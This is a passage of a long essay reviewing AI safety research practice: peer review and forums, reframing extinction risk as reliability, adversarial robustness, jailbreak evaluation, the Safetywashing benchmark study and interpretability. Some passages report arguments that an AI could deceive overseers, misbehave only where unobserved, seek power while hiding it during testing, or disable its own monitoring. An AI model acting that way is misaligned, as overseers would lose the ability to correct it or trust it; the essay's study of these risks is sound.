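Another reader of Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, or said their journals had reasons for rejecting such work. Others said the article had too little code or mathematics for them to judge, and that they couldn't even call it wrong because they weren't sure what it meant.

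Clearer writing would help only with the second reaction. An author can define the terms, cite earlier work, state the main claim precisely and post the result as a preprint without involving a referee. Much of Krueger's case is about these practices, including his point about reaching strangers, and so is Manheim's complaint about sloppy posts. Byrnes already followed most of them. They take some work, but not much for someone who knows how to write a paper. Manheim had to rewrite two pieces of forum work heavily to turn them into preprints, but considered both worth the effort.

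One objection to publishing outside peer review is that hiring committees and readers who don't know the author want somebody competent and independent to have checked the work, and good prose can't replace that check. A forum's reputation can also count against an author. Krueger has written that some established academics consider LessWrong's users confident and ignorant. Transformer added that researchers outside academia give up some of the public's trust in scientists, citing a Pew survey in which a large majority of Americans expected scientists to act in the public interest. But the survey was about scientists in general, so it can't show how much of that trust depends on peer review.

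Referees rarely repeat an experiment, so an accepted paper may rest on a result that nobody else has checked. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, and new papers can rarely cite replications because nobody has had time to do them. Still, the results suggest that the field lacks independent checking, which neither forums nor conferences reliably provide.

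### Attempts at faster review

Some alignment researchers think the problem is with conferences, not refereeing. The *Proceedings of ILIAD*, whose first issue contained nine workshop papers, pays its reviewers and has them write public abstracts. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, announced a larger journal along the same lines. It would begin with theoretical work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine learning conference because it doesn't beat a benchmark. A reviewer would write a guide to each accepted paper, explaining whom it is for, what it contributes and where to be careful. The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. *An alignment journal features and policies* adds the aim of making the best alignment results understandable to outsiders, including funders.

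MacKinlay and Riedel admitted that the journal could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming one more thing to chase for status. Its plans already reflect some of the pressures Byrnes wanted to avoid. When a reader asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, which he thought most of the key questions required, a team member answered that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field.

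## The case that reframing hides the real concern

Researchers can say plainly on a forum that they fear human extinction, but those who wrote for machine learning conferences usually described milder concerns, such as reliability, accidents or unusual inputs. Critics of this reframing object that a field can welcome research on reliability without considering the fear that led people to propose it. The objection applies even to excellent research, because it concerns the reasons authors give for why the work matters.

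### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) listed four problems as ready for research. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Robustness meant withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. A driverless car may recognise ordinary stop signs but fail on one printed on a shirt, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring meant helping people notice danger, for instance by searching a model for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might open the door to any intruder who wore a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment meant steering machine learning systems, and systemic safety meant reducing the hazards of deploying them.

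The paper argued for urgency with examples from the history of engineering. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Neither example involves extinction, but the paper hinted at a larger worry. It defined safety research as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" and warned that people who misjudge when to trust a model may cede too much control to it.

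In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside explained the omission in the fifth post of "Pragmatic AI Safety". They wrote that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then went through many of the same research areas and gave the existential reasons openly.

Their treatment of honest AI shows how much the explanation changed. The 2021 paper observed that language models made up fluent explanations and sometimes gave worse answers than they could have, so the people monitoring them needed outputs that reflected what the models had learned. The 2022 post warned that a model capable of strategic deception might hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. A reliable test for dishonesty could expose such plans in time. The post also called the idea of faithful outputs "a very easy sell to the ML community".

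Hendrycks's post is better evidence of a deliberate omission than anything Amodei said about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because Hendrycks was the lead author of the paper he was describing and gave the audience's attitude as the reason. The post doesn't show that anything in his paper was false. His three co-authors on the paper didn't write the post, so it is weak evidence about what they had in mind.

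### Krueger on the taboo

Krueger described the same period in a 2026 memoir about the field's changing attitudes. He wrote that AI safety entered mainstream machine learning in a "sanitized" form, without existential risk, because the rest of the field would accept no other. By 2022, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had were coming to him with serious worries about extinction. But "an aura of taboo remained", and researchers would hint at the subject and watch the other person's reaction before saying more. Krueger thought the taboo was holding back acceptance of the risk, and he later initiated the 2023 public statement on extinction.

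The account rests on Krueger's memory alone, and he had campaigned for frankness. It also leaves open whether reframing made the taboo better or worse. Reframing can't have created the taboo, since Russell had already noticed in the late 1990s that most of his colleagues didn't want to discuss the long-term effects of AI. But reframing may have prolonged it. If ten professors in a department privately worry about extinction but publish only on reliability, each sees nine colleagues who seem to care only about reliability, and keeps quiet. A supporter of the credibility strategy could answer that without the reliability papers, the ten would have had no common subject and no way to hint at their worry.

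### Four costs

The most obvious problem with reframing is that readers do not learn the motive for the research. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing. In November 2022 Aaronson had just begun a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he admitted in a talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. Not knowing the motive can also affect the research. A researcher who studies honesty because chatbots make things up can reasonably stop once they rarely do so, but one who fears a model that conceals its plans would have to continue, because such a model might be accurate about everything else.

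Words also change meaning, especially "alignment". Krueger recalls that most of the field once dismissed the alignment problem, then accepted it as a core technical problem within a few years of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Only skilled users could bring out some of GPT-3's abilities, so getting a model to do what people asked was plainly useful. He describes the new default attitude as being that of course there was an alignment problem, but it wasn't an existential risk. Two researchers could now agree that alignment was important while one meant a chatbot that follows instructions and the other meant a superintelligence that doesn't seize power. Hendrycks's use of the word also changed, since the 2021 paper classed honesty under monitoring and the 2022 post classed it under alignment. The post reports, without endorsing it, a complaint that linking alignment with ethics would intimidate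 technical researchers, who would rather talk about "task preferences", such as which of two summaries a reader likes better.

Reframing can also blur the line between safety research and capabilities research. Hendrycks and Woodside distinguished an honest model, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, whose statements must also be correct. A developer can make a model more truthful by teaching it more, which is a gain in capability. Largely for this reason, Hendrycks and Woodside chose honesty as their research topic, whereas the 2021 paper had treated honest and truthful outputs together. The distinction matters to readers who fear a very capable system that lies, but those who want a reliable product have little reason to make it. A field that overlooks it is open to safetywashing, the presentation of general capability gains as progress in safety.

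Hendrycks and colleagues said in 2021 that they would focus on problems that greater capability was likely to make worse. Krueger thinks these problems become hard to separate from others once anyone approaches safety through ordinary machine learning. If so, stating the motive would help researchers notice this difficulty but wouldn't remove it.

Finally, readers who discover the motive later may feel misled. The anonymous thread *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*, posted on a forum devoted to mocking LessWrong and its circle, accused Ngo of a "rhetorical trick": rewriting Yudkowsky's doctrines in the jargon of machine learning. The forum's members are a poor sample of machine learning researchers, and the paper had stated its fears openly. But the thread shows how a hostile reader can treat respectable vocabulary as evidence of bad faith.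 Such a reader could support the same accusation against "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" by quoting its lead author.

### Reasons to write about reliability anyway

Near-term problems are real, so a paper on one of them can be justified by near-term reasons alone. A car that misreads a stop sign can kill somebody, and preventing this is useful even if the researcher has never considered superintelligence. This reply works well for a paper that reports an experiment, but less well for "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which advised researchers on what to prioritise, because priorities depend on which harms one fears. Someone worried about crashes and someone worried about an AI takeover might both list robustness and honesty, but they would probably divide a budget between the two very differently.

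Co-authors can also have different motives. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) borrows a distinction from political philosophy between a concept, a general idea that most people accept, and a conception, one detailed version of it. Nearly everybody values justice, for example, but people disagree about what it requires. Similarly, four co-authors can agree that a model should flag unusual inputs but hold different conceptions of the danger. A paper about reliability may then give the only reason that all four accept. *Views on AI aren't binary* also recommends that critics argue against the conceptions they find objectionable, and acknowledge good faith where it exists, instead of treating the whole subject as tainted.

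Understatement can also be accurate. In 2021 there was plenty of evidence that models failed on strange inputs and none that they were about to escape human control. A scientist who claims only what the evidence supports isn't hiding anything. This would be a complete defence if Hendrycks had given it, but he said instead that the audience wouldn't be receptive. Both reasons may have applied, and readers can't tell from the paper alone.

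### What counts as AI safety

Whether a paper on reliability disguises its subject depends partly on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compared three definitions in *What Is AI Safety?*. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether biased hiring software or rogue superintelligence. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

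Harding and Kirk-Giannini judged each conception by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. They thought the Catastrophic Conception failed the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. Present and future dangers also often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception fails because it leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

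If they are right, research on stop signs is AI safety in the full sense, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" did not misrepresent its subject. They also saw a danger in demanding that researchers declare a concern about the future. Two papers might report similar experiments, with only one claiming that the lessons will carry over to much more powerful systems. If the field were defined by concern about catastrophe, only that paper would count as AI safety. In practice this would favour people who already believed in the catastrophe.

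Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" as an example of the Catastrophic Conception. They read "long-tail risks" in the paper's definition of safety as roughly a synonym for catastrophic risks. So the wording did convey the motive, at least to two philosophers who knew the literature.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument from harm reduction is less convincing than it looks. They imagine a research community that chooses projects purely by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than a community with a narrower rule, which is close to true by definition. Real researchers have to estimate the harm each project would prevent, and their estimates depend heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank above other work, while Hendrycks thinks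 that some of it is extremely important. They could settle this only by discussing the probability of catastrophe openly. The Safety Conception therefore justifies publishing near-term work as safety research, but it gives authors no reason to keep quiet about their other motives for doing it.

Häggström does the opposite, using "AI safety" for work on existential risk and "AI ethics" for work on present concerns such as bias and privacy, though he accepts that the two overlap. He also questions the common objection that talking about extinction draws attention away from present harms. He cites a study that found AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after extinction had been in the news, and an experiment in which people were more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems after being exposed to AI safety concerns. Häggström, whose sympathies are mainly with AI safety, calls neither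 conclusive. Both studies concern public attention, and conference referees may react differently.

### A candid paper at ICML and ICLR

Ngo, then at OpenAI, tried telling machine learning researchers about the danger directly. The 2022 forum version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* was an introduction for readers who already knew machine learning. It warned that, without substantial action, AGIs "will likely use their intelligence to pursue goals which are very undesirable" for people. Ngo then wrote an academic version with Lawrence Chan of Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford.

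*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes that developers will train an AGI much as they trained ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people giving the feedback want the system both to look harmless and to get useful results. A system that understood how they checked its work could gain the most reward by misbehaving only where it expected nobody to notice. Punishing the cheating that people caught would teach it to cheat more subtly. As a small sign of such understanding, the paper reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of questions about matters such as its own architecture and training.

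The system might also learn the wrong goal, as the CoinRun program did. Ngo and his co-authors expected that an AGI with a mistaken goal of much wider scope would seek power and hide this tendency during testing.

ICML rejected the paper in 2023. Ngo complained on Twitter, in a post quoted in the mocking thread, that the conference allowed position papers but had found the main concerns too "speculative" and the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". A sympathetic commentator reported that the reviewers had liked the paper but the chair had overruled them. Both accounts come from people who favored the paper, and ICML might describe its reasons differently.

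In a preprint dated 1 September 2023, the paper's abstract still warned that misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world", a line that one mocking tweet had singled out after the rejection. By the time Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published the paper at ICLR, they had removed that line from the abstract and were writing of "hypothetical AGI systems". They had also added a sentence saying that conceptual analysis of existing findings is typical of ICLR position papers. This reads like an answer to ICML's objection, whether or not an ICLR referee repeated it.

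The danger is still clear in the published version. Its abstract says that AGIs could learn to deceive people and seek power, and its introduction cites earlier arguments that misaligned AGIs might "threaten human civilization". So by 2024 a leading conference would publish the worry in something close to its original form, though after an earlier rejection and with a milder abstract. The softer wording may have made no difference, since a different committee judged the paper after a year in which language models had improved quickly. One acceptance in 2024 is also weak evidence of how referees would have treated a similar paper in 2021, when Hendrycks and his colleagues had to choose their words.

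ICML's complaint about speculation reflected more than the taboo. Ngo and his colleagues had good evidence that programs exploit faulty rewards and learn unintended goals, but much less evidence that an AI's goals would become broad enough to threaten civilisation. An AI that managed a supermarket chain might want only as much money and influence as the chain needed, as most human managers do. Even a referee comfortable discussing extinction could have asked Ngo and his colleagues why the AI would want more. If they had written only about reliability, no referee would have had a reason to ask that question.

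## Whether robustness research drifted from its purpose

Researchers who wrote only about reliability avoided hard questions about extinction, but their work risked drifting from the problem that motivated it towards problems that were easier to publish. Adversarial robustness, a system's ability to resist inputs designed to fool it, is the best place to look for this drift because its leading researchers have publicly criticised its results for years. Some of them, such as Nicholas Carlini, came to the subject from computer security rather than from worry about runaway AI. Their experience still bears on the credibility strategy, because "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which Carlini co-wrote, recommended robustness to academics as safety research.

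### How small changes fool a classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could change a correctly classified picture too slightly for a person to notice and still get a different answer from the network. They suspected that such pictures were too rare to turn up in an ordinary test but lay close to nearly every picture in it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) described an adversarial example as an input with a small change, chosen to mislead the model as much as possible, that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

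Researchers then had to say what counted as small. The definition most of them adopted starts with a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*. An attacker may add a change *δ* to the picture, and picks the worst one within a fixed limit *ε*:

worst change = the *δ* that maximises *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

*L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change. In a common version, the size is the largest change to any single pixel and *ε* is 8/255. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a pixel with a brightness of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after the attacker makes the worst change he can find.

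This definition suits conference papers well because every author can use the same public set of pictures and the same *ε*, and the result is a single number. Researchers don't have to agree on who the attacker is or what he wants. If last year's best defence classified 50 percent of the pictures correctly under attack, one that manages 53 percent goes to the top of the leaderboard, and a referee can quickly see the improvement.

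Goodfellow and his colleagues had wanted something easy to score. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) says they intended small changes as a toy problem and hoped its solution would work on other problems too. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, so this is partly his own account.

### Real attackers and the standard rules

Gilmer and his colleagues found essentially the same rules for attackers in well over fifty recent papers on defences, many of which claimed to improve security. They looked for a real product or service that somebody would have reason to attack only with changes too small to see, and couldn't find one. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers don't mind a visibly cropped picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch,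 so they have no original to stay close to. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a driverless car. Gilmer and his colleagues pointed out that anyone who wanted cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind already blows some down.

Gilmer and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps submitting ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences made this attack easier because they made models less accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. It failed every time on digits that were still legible but had an altered background.

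Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about part of this. He thought that the number of mistakes a model makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it. A defence that reduces ordinary accuracy may therefore be worthwhile if attackers are common enough. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. He also thought that research on small changes could be useful basic science, whatever its value for security. Gilmer's group accepted this reason for doing the research, but asked researchers motivated by it to stop claiming that their work protected anyone.

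This history doesn't quite fit the usual idea of drift, because the early papers on small changes to pixels had no security motive. Researchers only later began to mention criminals in their introductions. But Goodfellow's hope was a real purpose, and by 2018 it had failed. The best defences trained models directly on the kind of change that the score measured, and they didn't seem to work against other kinds. Researchers kept publishing because they could still improve the score. Gilmer and colleagues remarked that the number of papers showed how much measurable rules encourage follow-up research, which is the benefit that Hendrycks and Woodside later claimed for metrics.

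Companies were not eager for the results either. According to *Ares* (2022), which introduced software for testing attacks and defences together, most organisations in an earlier survey knew about adversarial examples but thought the threat "looks futuristic". Machine learning researchers had said much the same about superintelligence. So a topic can become respected at conferences without convincing the people who run the systems that they have a problem.

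### What the defences achieved

A researcher who tests a new defence has to search for the worst change, and in general no efficient method is certain to find it. A poor search makes the defence look better than it is, so researchers get higher scores when they attack their own work badly, even if they are trying to be fair. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that Carlini and others had shown to be weaker than reported.

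In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini went through defences against adversarial examples from major security and machine learning venues, marked one after another "broken", and asked whether the field had made any progress. He found six years of work on adversarial examples less impressive than three years of work on generating images. The next year, in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) reported that he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking thirteen more defences.

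These failures reflect badly on peer review, since referees accepted the papers without discovering that the defences did not work. They also support the bounded definition, since Carlini could prove the authors wrong because they had stated exactly what their defences were supposed to withstand. Yudkowsky's complaint that people in AI safety cannot tell real progress from noise is less true of this subject, where specialists could tell, though it took them months and happened only after publication.

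Part of the problem was that researchers used the same score for different aims. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) separated three of them: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against attacks people might really carry out. A defence against tiny changes to pixels might advance the second aim without helping with the third. Later, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini presented his own field as "a cautionary tale" about what theirs might look like in ten years.

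### Language models make the score less reliable

Much of the field has since moved to language models, where the threats are more realistic. In *Position*, a paper that Carlini co-wrote and ICML published in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged that the old problem of small changes remained largely unsolved after a decade. They thought the newer research was in a worse state, with problems that were harder to define, solve and evaluate.

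Defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards, are hard to evaluate. Somebody has to decide whether each answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly leave the decision to another language model. Many of these automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing whatever the judge misses. A chatbot that refuses every request would score perfectly, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well, and people disagree about what is useful. Companies also change their commercial models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

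Gilmer's group had asked for realistic threats, but researchers who studied them no longer had a reliable way to score their results. Rando and colleagues discussed the more optimistic view that the work is harder because researchers are finally studying the real problem. They agreed that demonstrating a clear and immediate danger is worthwhile even without a precise measure of harm. For scientific understanding, though, they recommended returning to narrow, formal problems, arguing that a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve vaguer ones. They knew how badly the first toy problem had gone, but their recommendation doesn't answer Gilmer's objection, because a solution to a new toy problem might fail to carry over just as the old ones did.

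Researchers still had an incentive to publish after the field lost a good score. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complained that jailbreaks were becoming "a new ImageNet competition" instead of improving anyone's understanding of security, and he advised researchers not to work on new ones unless they had a very good reason. One objection among the responses he collected on ICLR Blogposts was that people are bad at judging the impact of their own work and tend to believe that theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should judge it too. But many reviewers write similar papers themselves, so being strict would mean rejecting work like their own.

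### Christiano's case for adversarial training

A problem can be worth solving even when progress on it is slow. In the 2019 interview that Bensinger reproduced, Christiano explained why people worried about the long term should care about robustness. Ordinary training corrects an AI system only on the cases it encounters. Suppose developers delegate a lot of important work to many AI systems, and some unusual situation would make them all fail irreversibly. If that situation never came up in training, the training would not have discouraged the failure.

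In adversarial training, a person or another program acts as an adversary and invents situations in which the system might fail catastrophically. Developers run the system on these situations and train it not to fail. The method's basic limit, as Christiano saw it, is that the adversary won't think of everything. Verification is partly a response to that limit, because it tries to prove that a system meets some requirement across a whole range of inputs. He thought it useful for researchers to gain experience with both methods, learn where they fail and apply them to richer requirements.

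A richer requirement might be that an AI system never disables its own monitoring, which has little to do with the brightness of pixels. Christiano's argument therefore supports the skills that robustness researchers were learning more than the score they were competing on. He also wanted people with long-term concerns to concentrate on problems that companies wouldn't have to solve anyway to make useful products. Everyday reliability mostly isn't such a problem, but rare catastrophic failures may be, since a product can make money for years before one happens.

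*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, makes a related case. Most alignment schemes use helper models to train or check the main system. If the main system can exploit faults in a helper, it may be rewarded for something its makers never wanted. This makes robustness central to safety, but the article notes that the problem had already received a lot of attention and that progress had been modest. It argues instead for research on alignment schemes that would still work with vulnerable helpers, because hardly anyone was doing it.

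AI companies now use some robustness methods in their products. They train chatbots against attacks that have already succeeded and add separate classifiers to catch harmful material. Rando and colleagues accepted that layered safeguards have protected users and that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones. But they thought defences against the worst attacks had barely improved and that most models would still produce harmful output under attack. Complicated safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to test a system properly. Christiano's argument is about the worst case, so safeguards that stop most attackers only partly meet it. Neither training on past attacks nor adding classifiers requires a limit on changes to pixels, so these methods are better evidence for adversarial training in general than for the pixel problem that so many papers studied.

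### How "Safetywashing" tested the benchmarks

Even a realistic benchmark can mislead if models do better on it just by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked dozens of benchmarks for this problem. Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had used anomaly detection to make the same point two years earlier.

The researchers first needed one number for each model's general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that those with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

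Next they computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model. With two benchmarks on which the same models tend to do well, this is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. With all 12 benchmarks, the sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. The resulting capability scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model.

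Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100 percent when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −100 percent when one reverses the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties:

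correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The table below shows this calculation for five models. The capability scores come from real models in the study, but the safety scores are invented, so letters replace the models' names.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness quiz (rank) | Attacks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.58 (1) | 58% (1) | 61% (3) |
| B | 1.10 (2) | 45% (3) | 52% (4) |
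| C | 0.72 (3) | 49% (2) | 40% (5) |
| D | −1.86 (4) | 33% (4) | 83% (1) |
| E | −7.56 (5) | 24% (5) | 70% (2) |

On the quiz, only B and C change places. Each has a *d*² of 1, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. A company could move up this ranking just by building a bigger model. For the attacks, the sum of *d*² is 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 30, and the correlation is 1 − 180/120, or −50 percent. The more capable models tend to do worse on the attacks, so a company would probably have to address attacks specifically to improve its score.

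### Which benchmarks track capability

Benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so Ren and colleagues considered a safety benchmark that correlated with general ability at a similar level not very distinct from a test of ability. They called anything below 40 percent low. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. For the two image benchmarks in this selection, ImageNet-A and small changes to photographs, the measure of ability is accuracy on ImageNet.

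| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising naturally confusing photographs | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handling sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
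| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Small changes to photographs | Resisting the worst change within *ε* | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

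The results differ between two kinds of robustness research. Better models have learned to handle ImageNet-A and ANLI, which are fixed collections of difficult examples, but ordinary improvements in accuracy do not seem to solve the much-criticised problem of small changes. This agrees with a claim in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), another paper Carlini worked on, that robustness measures progress "orthogonal to performance". It does not answer the complaint from Gilmer's group that the score corresponded to few real threats, because a benchmark can be distinct from capability and still irrelevant to safety. Ren and colleagues made the same reservation when they wrote that a low correlation with capability does not indicate a benchmark's quality.

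The −41.8 percent figure comes from more than 60 image models, nearly all of them adversarially trained at different strengths. Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the figure may partly reflect that trade-off rather than what happens as normally trained models improve.

WMDP shows how a negative correlation with capability can mislead. The benchmark tests models on dangerous knowledge and scores them in reverse, so models that know more do worse. Its scores correlate with capability as strongly as TruthfulQA's, in the opposite direction. A company couldn't use them to pass off a more knowledgeable model as safer, but they are still far from independent of general ability.

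### What a high correlation can show

Ren and colleagues concluded from the high correlations that if models get better at something whenever companies make them bigger, safety researchers should probably work on problems that greater size won't solve. This is good advice about where to put effort, but a benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A hospital that wants to use a chatbot still has to know how often it repeats medical myths, whatever caused it to improve.

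Such a benchmark can also compare two methods fairly if researchers apply both to the same model. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models is therefore 95.5 percent, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration alone. Ren and colleagues conceded that the Brier score may still work well for comparing techniques on a single model.

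They doubted that researchers would stick to such comparisons. Early work on image corruption, such as blur and noise, used measures that adjusted for a model's general accuracy. Later papers increasingly used measures that didn't. BBQ, a bias benchmark, included a set of questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the clear questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, and noted that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported them as a safety result. These are clearer cases of drift than the history of small changes, because the better practice came first in both.

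Ren and colleagues' criticism of scalable oversight is less convincing. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY in experiments on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score on the questions reflects its ability, but these experiments test whether a particular method helps the supervisor reach the right answer, which Ren and colleagues did not measure. Correlations between benchmarks give even less support to their conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm".

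A correlation might also arise because the companies with the most capable models spend the most on safety training. Ren and colleagues found some evidence that this is not the full explanation. When they repeated the analysis on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7 percent correlation with capability.

With only 26 models in the study, a correlation between about −39 and 39 percent could easily be chance, and the models weren't independent, since eight belonged to a single Qwen family. The −31.4 percent for jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that more capable models resist them less. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed if, as Rando and colleagues allowed in 2025, newer models are generally harder to attack. Ren and colleagues expected such changes and recommended remeasuring the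 correlations as training methods develop. ANLI may once have measured something separate from general ability.

Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons why people present capability gains as safety. Readers assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that will appeal to funders. They did not measure how common each reason is, but all three depend on safety having become respectable enough to be worth claiming, which was the aim of the credibility strategy. If the strategy also attracts people who would have done the same work under another name, it raises the number of apparent recruits in the break-even model but lowers *q*, the relevant share of their work.

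## Whether interpretability research gained standing and kept its purpose

Robustness researchers had a shared score early on and published mostly at conferences. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network from the inside, had no such score, and the people who built it up mostly stayed away from conferences for years. They published much of their influential work in an online journal, on their employers' websites and on forums, yet the field grew large enough for workshops at ICML and NeurIPS. Many of them also worried about existential risk from the start, so their history helps show whether that worry keeps research relevant.

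### What the research tries to explain

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs are good, but nobody decides what each number is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps that lead from input to output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, cites an early definition that compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In the strict sense of the term, researchers must also show that a mechanism causes a behaviour, for example by disabling the mechanism and checking whether the behaviour stops. Many people now use the term for any research on a model's internals.

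The standard example is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Components called attention heads bring information forward from earlier tokens. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Ferreira" and has just reached "Mrs" again. One head has already labelled each token with the token before it, so "Ferreira" has the label "after Mrs". A later head, the induction head, finds the token with that label and makes the model more likely to write "Ferreira" next. The two heads can continue the sequence ABABA with a B in the same way.

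This explains a small piece of behaviour well. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating and how it gets from the earlier B to its final prediction.

### From Distill to ICML

Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google Brain, launched the journal Distill in 2017 with support from several AI companies. It published machine learning articles with interactive diagrams. In Y Combinator's launch announcement, *Distill*, one backer hoped that such articles might eventually become a way of doing research as well as explaining it. Distill (2018) reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, enough to put it in the top 2 percent of indexed journals. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a small journal can more easily publish mostly influential papers. Distill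 gave researchers an alternative to conferences but kept peer review, and it made the reviews of its published articles public.

Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series called the Circuits thread. They argued that a network for classifying images is made of features people can recognise, connected by algorithms people can follow. Olah called the approach "mechanistic" to distinguish it from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. These maps highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to a decision.

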